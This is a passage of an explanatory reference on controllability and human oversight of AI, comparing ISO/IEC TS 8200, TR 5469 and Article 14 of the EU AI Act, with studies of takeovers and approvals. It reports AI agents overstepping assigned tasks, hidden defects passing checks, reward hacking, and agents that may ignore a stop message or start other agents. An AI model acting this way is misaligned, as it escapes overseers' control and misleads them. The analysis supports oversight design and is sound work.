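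Some supervisors do not take over at all. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The investigators found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact, although drivers just ahead had swerved around the same obstacles. They blamed overreliance on the automation in one crash and thought it likely in the other, where the driver was also impaired and speeding. Ford's monitoring system was supposed to keep drivers attentive, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer. The two crashes cannot show how often supervision fails, but they show the need for a reliable way to check that a supervisor is paying attention.

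The kind of hazard also affects how drivers take over. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator take over for a pedestrian or a crash scene. The drivers had no other task, were holding a conversation, or were keeping information in memory. The hazard affected their driving more than the distraction did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. A manufacturer that tests takeovers with one type of obstacle should be careful about applying the result to another.

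### How well people approve decisions

Most recent research on approval concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through other software. These agents work in offices rather than factories, but their supervisors have the same job as those in clause 8.2. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write small programs with a coding agent that sometimes made a hidden mistake. The participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 79 per cent of the misses they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Human supervisors, like classifiers, can be overconfident, so asking them whether they are sure is a poor safeguard. Skill helped, with beginners fixing about 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though the study had only six beginners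 and seven advanced programmers.

People without a software background did not do much better at simple yes-or-no decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action let through about 40 per cent of the actions that overstepped. Those who set standing rules in advance did 20 percentage points worse, mainly because they chose "ask me" for most rules and then approved the requests.

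Human approval is an even weaker safeguard when users must review many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

The same thing can happen to professionals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in San Francisco that disabled traffic lights. The company's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and ask for remote help when unsure, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Two ideas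 from clause 10 apply here: stopping may be safe for one car but block a city's streets when many cars do it, and a team of human approvers that serves a whole fleet is a common cause of failure across its cars.

Tools that show outcomes seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people one of four approval screens and collected 960 decisions. Participants approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests with a plain prompt, and 24 per cent with a screen that stated the combined effect of the pending action and the steps before it. Much of the improvement came from having more information, since a chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 per cent, and the remaining difference could be chance. With the combined-effect screen, decisions also took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, reported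 workload rose by more than half, and participants approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

The "what if" tool suits decisions that can wait, because a thirty-three-second delay is acceptable before an agent sends an email but too long when a pedestrian is in the way. Clause 8.2 puts such a tool at usage level C or D, outside the safety function. This classification seems too lenient if the supervisor depends on the tool, because a wrong forecast can then lead directly to a wrong approval.

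### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by giving it a numerical reward for good results. The model can learn to score well in a way that defeats the purpose, which is called "reward hacking". TR 5469 covers this in one paragraph, with one example of a camera system that earns rewards for detecting people. The system therefore follows the people it has already found and may miss a critical event elsewhere.

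ISO/IEC suggest two remedies. An independent system can verify the rewards the AI claims and keep learning to counter reward hacking. Alternatively, developers can beforehand train a separate reward function that depends only on the desired outcome. For the camera, that could be a reward for covering the whole area.

The 2026 experiments on agents support the call for independence only indirectly, because they tested finished agents and not rewards during training. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that recorded what an agent did and ignored the agent's own account. It detected 89 per cent of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3 to 5 per cent. Dissanayake and colleagues planted hidden defects in code. The faulty code passed every visible check and the human supervisor accepted it most of the time, which also shows why a good score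 is weak evidence.

Neither experiment tested the suggestion that the checker should keep learning against the AI. This is the riskier part of the advice, because the AI may learn to exploit the checker's blind spots instead of doing the job properly. At usage levels A1 to C, learning also has to stop before the equipment goes into service, and the engineers would then have to validate two learned systems instead of one.

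## ISO/IEC TS 8200: control points and the handover of control

A person who takes over from a machine needs to know what the machine is doing and needs a way to change it. TS 8200 is built around these two needs. In ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), controllability is the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning, and a system can have it under two conditions:

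1. The system can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

An operator needs both information from the system and the ability to command it. If a drone sends clear video but doesn't respond to commands, its operator can't prevent a crash. If it responds to commands but sends nothing back, the operator may order it to land on a motorway without realizing it.

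TS 8200 has a much wider scope than TR 5469. It applies to any organization that develops or uses automated AI systems, so it covers a bank's credit software as well as a robot.

### The vocabulary of control

The terms are easier to follow on a single machine. The drone in the last column is an invented example.

| Term | Meaning in TS 8200 | On a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | An authorized human or another external agent that exercises control | A remote operator, or a conventional flight program |
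| Control point | A part of the system's interface where control can be applied | The commands for route, speed and parcel release |
| Span of control | The subset of control points for one specific purpose | Route and speed, for steering around a crane |
| Disengagement | A controller releases a set of control points | The flight program gives up route and speed |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points, sometimes with a confirmation | The operator takes route and speed |
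| Transfer of control | The change of controller, made up of disengagement and engagement | Both steps together |
| Cost of control | The resources that control uses and its effects on the surroundings | Battery charge, delay, noise over a garden |

A transfer changes only who holds the control points. An operator who has just taken over a drone's route and speed has not yet moved it. For control to be effective, ISO/IEC also expect the controller to use the correct span, the side effects to be acceptable and the control to work as intended. The span would be wrong, for example, if an operator who needed to steer the drone around a crane controlled its speed but not its route.

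Controllers can learn the system's state by requesting values, receiving signals that the system sends, or watching what it physically does. Designers can build dedicated control points or use ordinary functions that also work as control points. For instance, the drone's "return to depot" command may exist for the end of the working day, but it also gets the drone out of danger.

### Two systems in one

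TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that implements the AI and one that implements controllability. The second, called the "external agent", must be external to the AI but can be in the same machine. For example, a flight program on board a drone can be the external agent.

Like the supervision functions of TR 5469, this division helps most when engineers can verify the controlling part but not the AI.

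The introduction to TS 8200 does not "presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". That is reasonable for a technical document, since software can stop a motor long before a person notices a problem. Awkwardly, though, a controller may be as hard to verify as the system it controls, because ISO/IEC allow the external agent to use reinforcement learning for its control logic. The definition of a controller does not settle who can overrule one. It is also unclear whether "authorized" in the definition applies only to the human or also to the other external agent, which matters if an intruder's program takes over the control points.

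### States, safe and otherwise

A drone can have countless combinations of position, speed and battery level, so designers have to reduce these to a manageable list of states, such as cruising, hovering and landing. ISO/IEC TS 8200 recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough for testing, be observable to qualified people and be reachable through defined operations.

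A state is safe if it "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". All other states are unsafe, including uncertain states. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible instructions or cannot execute them, for example because of a broken connection.

The TS 8200 definition of a safe state differs in three ways from the functional-safety definition, which is a condition of the equipment without intolerable risk. It sets no threshold of tolerable risk, it covers unwanted consequences of any kind, whereas functional safety covers harm, and it requires that control is not lost. Suppose a power cut stops a garage door halfway. A functional safety engineer may well consider the stationary door to be in a safe state. If the door also no longer responds to any command, it is out of control under TS 8200 and therefore unsafe. The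 stricter definition is useful here because someone may be trapped inside the garage. But engineers who follow both documents will need to say which kind of safe state they mean, especially where cutting the power is the protective measure.

The lack of a threshold is also a problem, because almost any state can have some unwanted consequence. In ISO/IEC's own example, an AI system wrongly predicts that a customer will not repay a loan, and so blocks the approval. ISO/IEC class this as a failure to operate as specified that does not put the system in an unsafe state. A system can indeed fail safely, or work as specified and still be dangerous. But the customer did not want to be refused, so the example works only if "unwanted" has a narrower meaning or depends on whose wishes count. Elsewhere ISO/IEC refer to target states that stakeholders accept "according to a set of requirements", which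 is a more practical test.

ISO/IEC point out that TR 5469 uses the word "control" in two senses. Controlling equipment means the same there as in TS 8200. Controlling risk means assessing and reducing it, which is a management task, and TS 8200 does not use "control" in that sense.

### A drone changes hands

The following example of a handover is this reference's own. A navigation model steers a delivery drone at 15 m/s. A conventional onboard flight program is the controller and has three control points: route, speed and parcel release. The cameras pick up a crane that the model cannot classify, so the program decides to pass control of the drone to a remote operator.

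| Step | Flight program holds | Operator holds | Nobody holds | Likely state under TS 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The program makes the drone hover and calls the operator, who sees its position and camera picture | Route, speed, parcel release | Nothing | Nothing | Safe |
| 2. The program releases route and speed | Parcel release | Nothing | Route, speed | Uncertain, so unsafe |
| 3. The operator takes over route | Parcel release | Route | Speed | Uncertain, so unsafe |
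| 4. The link drops | Parcel release | Route, in name only | Speed | Out of control |
| 5. After two seconds of silence, the program takes back route and speed and flies to a reserve landing site | Route, speed, parcel release | Nothing | Nothing | Safe, if the site is clear |

Under TS 8200, the drone is already unsafe at step 4, which gives the designer a reason to include the two-second timer. A functional safety engineer could still call it safe for as long as the battery lasts, because it is hovering and has hurt nobody.

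Hovering first made the failure much less dangerous. If the program had released its control points while the drone was cruising, the drone would have flown 30 m towards the crane during those two seconds. Hovering adds to the energy the transfer uses and delays the parcel. If hovering takes 400 watts and the handover lasts 20 seconds, it uses 8,000 joules, or about 2.2 watt-hours.

The designer's mistake was to let the program give up its control points before the operator was ready to take them. A possible remedy uses two terms from the ISO/IEC vocabulary. An "atomic operation" is one that the system performs completely or not at all, and a "transaction" is a group of related operations that the system completes all together or not at all. If the drone records who holds each control point and changes the entries for route and speed in a single transaction, every control point always has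 a holder. If the link fails before the change, the program stays in control.

But the link can also fail just after the change. The operator then holds both control points but has not received the confirmation, so does not know who is flying. Further confirmations don't solve this, which is called the Two Generals' Problem, because the last message can always get lost. The drone therefore needs the timer even with a perfect transaction.

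ISO/IEC describe how a system can return to its original state after a failed change of state, then try again or stay there. This works if the drone goes back to hovering, but resuming the original flight would be a bad idea because the crane is still there. Some changes can't be undone, such as dropping a parcel, and ISO/IEC advise considering irreversible side effects carefully.

### From the proposal to the published text

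The proposal for TS 8200 dates from August 2021. ISO/IEC put the final draft to the national bodies from 26 December 2023 to 20 February 2024. Several statements in the proposal's account of its purpose reappear in the introduction to the published text, often in weaker form:

| Subject | 2021 proposal | 2024 introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of transfer | Transfer "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits | Transfer "ideally" happens within reasonable limits |
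| Where transfer is possible | Designers should consider the exact points | Designers can consider the exact points |
| Cost of transfer | Stakeholders consider it, and it determines how effective controllability is | Stakeholders can consider it |
| Testing | The effectiveness of transfer needs testing | The effectiveness of control is testable |
| Decisions without oversight | Wrong ones can have bad consequences | Any of them can have unwanted consequences |

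Under the ISO/IEC proposal, external control was also meant to keep systems "within functional safety limits". The corresponding passage in the 2024 text omits that phrase, but clause 5 still lists functional safety among the things controllability can improve.

Most of the softer wording was already in ISO/IEC's draft of late 2023, so the final vote did not cause it. The change may also be less significant than it looks, because ISO/IEC's drafting rules keep requirements out of introductions and TS 8200 has a separate subclause for requirements. The last row of the table, however, is broader than before, and where the proposal mentioned end-users, the published text refers to the safety of "users and other persons", which for a drone includes everyone underneath it.

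The requirements are harder to judge because the public preview ends near the start of clause 6. ISO sells the full 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs. According to the contents list, the rest of clause 6 covers the process of control, uncertainty during a transfer, methods for estimating costs, and collaborative control. Clause 7 sets general requirements, adds others for systems that continue learning, and defines levels of controllability, all in about two pages. Clause 8 gives design advice, including on training data and safety-critical systems. Clause 9 covers testing, and two annexes contain sample documentation for the results. The details of what a system must do to meet the requirements, and of how the levels differ, are only in the paid text.

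National editions have not made *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* more accessible. SIS (2024) in Sweden and CSA in Canada have both adopted it, but SIS charges for its edition too. The Russian edition, Ростехрегулирование's *Искусственный интеллект. Управляемость автоматизированных систем искусственного интеллекта* (2023), took effect on 1 January 2024, before the international vote had ended, and expires on 1 January 2027. It is based on an earlier committee draft, so it is not a reliable guide to the 2024 requirements.

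### Human oversight and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". This is correct, because people cannot oversee a system if they cannot see its state or give it instructions. But the takeover studies show that people can still oversee a controllable system badly.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system.

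TS 8200's first condition supports monitoring the system and its second supports stopping it, both of which Article 14 covers. Neither condition addresses overreliance. The documents also differ on who or what can be the controller, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. A drone that only a flight program can control may be controllable under TS 8200, but it would fail Article 14 if it were a high-risk system.

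The stop procedure must halt the system "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. A machine that has stopped but no longer responds can be in a safe state under one of the two meanings in SC 42's documents but not under the other. Neither meaning clearly fits credit scoring, which the Act generally treats as high-risk. Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a wrongly refused loan can matter under the Act even though ISO/IEC's example does not count it as unsafe.

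A manufacturer cannot prove compliance with Article 14 by following TS 8200. The Act presumes conformity for those who follow European harmonized standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A European standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, is in preparation. The British edition of the draft, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out for comment on 30 July 2026, so the standard was probably still a draft in December. According to BSI, it will contain requirements and guidance on human oversight, mainly for organizations "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, which are the Act's terms for what providers do.

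SC 42's WG 3 is also responsible for ISO/IEC 42105, whose draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), went to the national bodies on 24 November 2025. The German public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026. The draft "extends ISO/IEC TS 8200" and defines human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems. It therefore specifies that the overseer is a person, which TS 8200 left open. As its title indicates, however, it offers guidance, so a manufacturer would still need the European standard for requirements tied to the Act.

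### Do the conditions suit AI agents?

SC 42 proposed TS 8200 in 2021, before AI agents based on language models were in common use. Such an agent reads files, runs commands and sends messages, and its state is much harder to describe than a drone's. That state includes the text the model has read, the commands still running and the passwords it can use. ISO/IEC acknowledge part of this problem, writing that "unidentified states can always exist" because nobody can determine in advance everything a deep learning model may output.

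Taken with the rule that uncertain states are unsafe, this means no one could ever show that an agent will remain in safe states by listing them. A developer can instead define states for the software that runs the model, such as waiting, reading, asking for approval and executing a command. These states are few and easy to log and test, but they are coarse, since "executing a command" covers both listing the contents of a folder and deleting it. The developer therefore also has to limit what the agent can reach, so that it can do little damage even in a state nobody foresaw.

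An agent's description of its own state is weak evidence for the first condition, because the same model produces both the description and the actions. Hossain and colleagues' monitor avoided this problem by recording what the agent did.

The second condition raises a different problem, because a user's "stop" message is just one more input to the model, which may continue anyway. Ending the program, withdrawing its password or cutting its network connection does not depend on how the model responds, so these are much better control points, provided that the agent cannot change them. ISO/IEC's division into two systems suits agents well because the controlling part can be ordinary software around the model.

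The definition of an out-of-control state fits agents less well because it covers only systems that *cannot* receive or execute instructions. An agent may receive an instruction and be able to follow it, but not do so. ISO/IEC list "system defection" among the possible causes. This is probably a mistake for "defect", though the literal meaning would describe a disobedient agent. A revised definition should cover any system that does not carry out a feasible instruction, whatever the reason.

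Stopping an agent may also leave work half done. If a controller ends the program while it is moving customer records, some records may be duplicated and others lost. Transactions help, as they do with the drone, because the software can hold back all the changes until the last one is ready. They cannot recall an email that has already been sent, or stop a second agent that the first one started on another computer. The controller needs to know that the second agent exists and to have separate control points for it.
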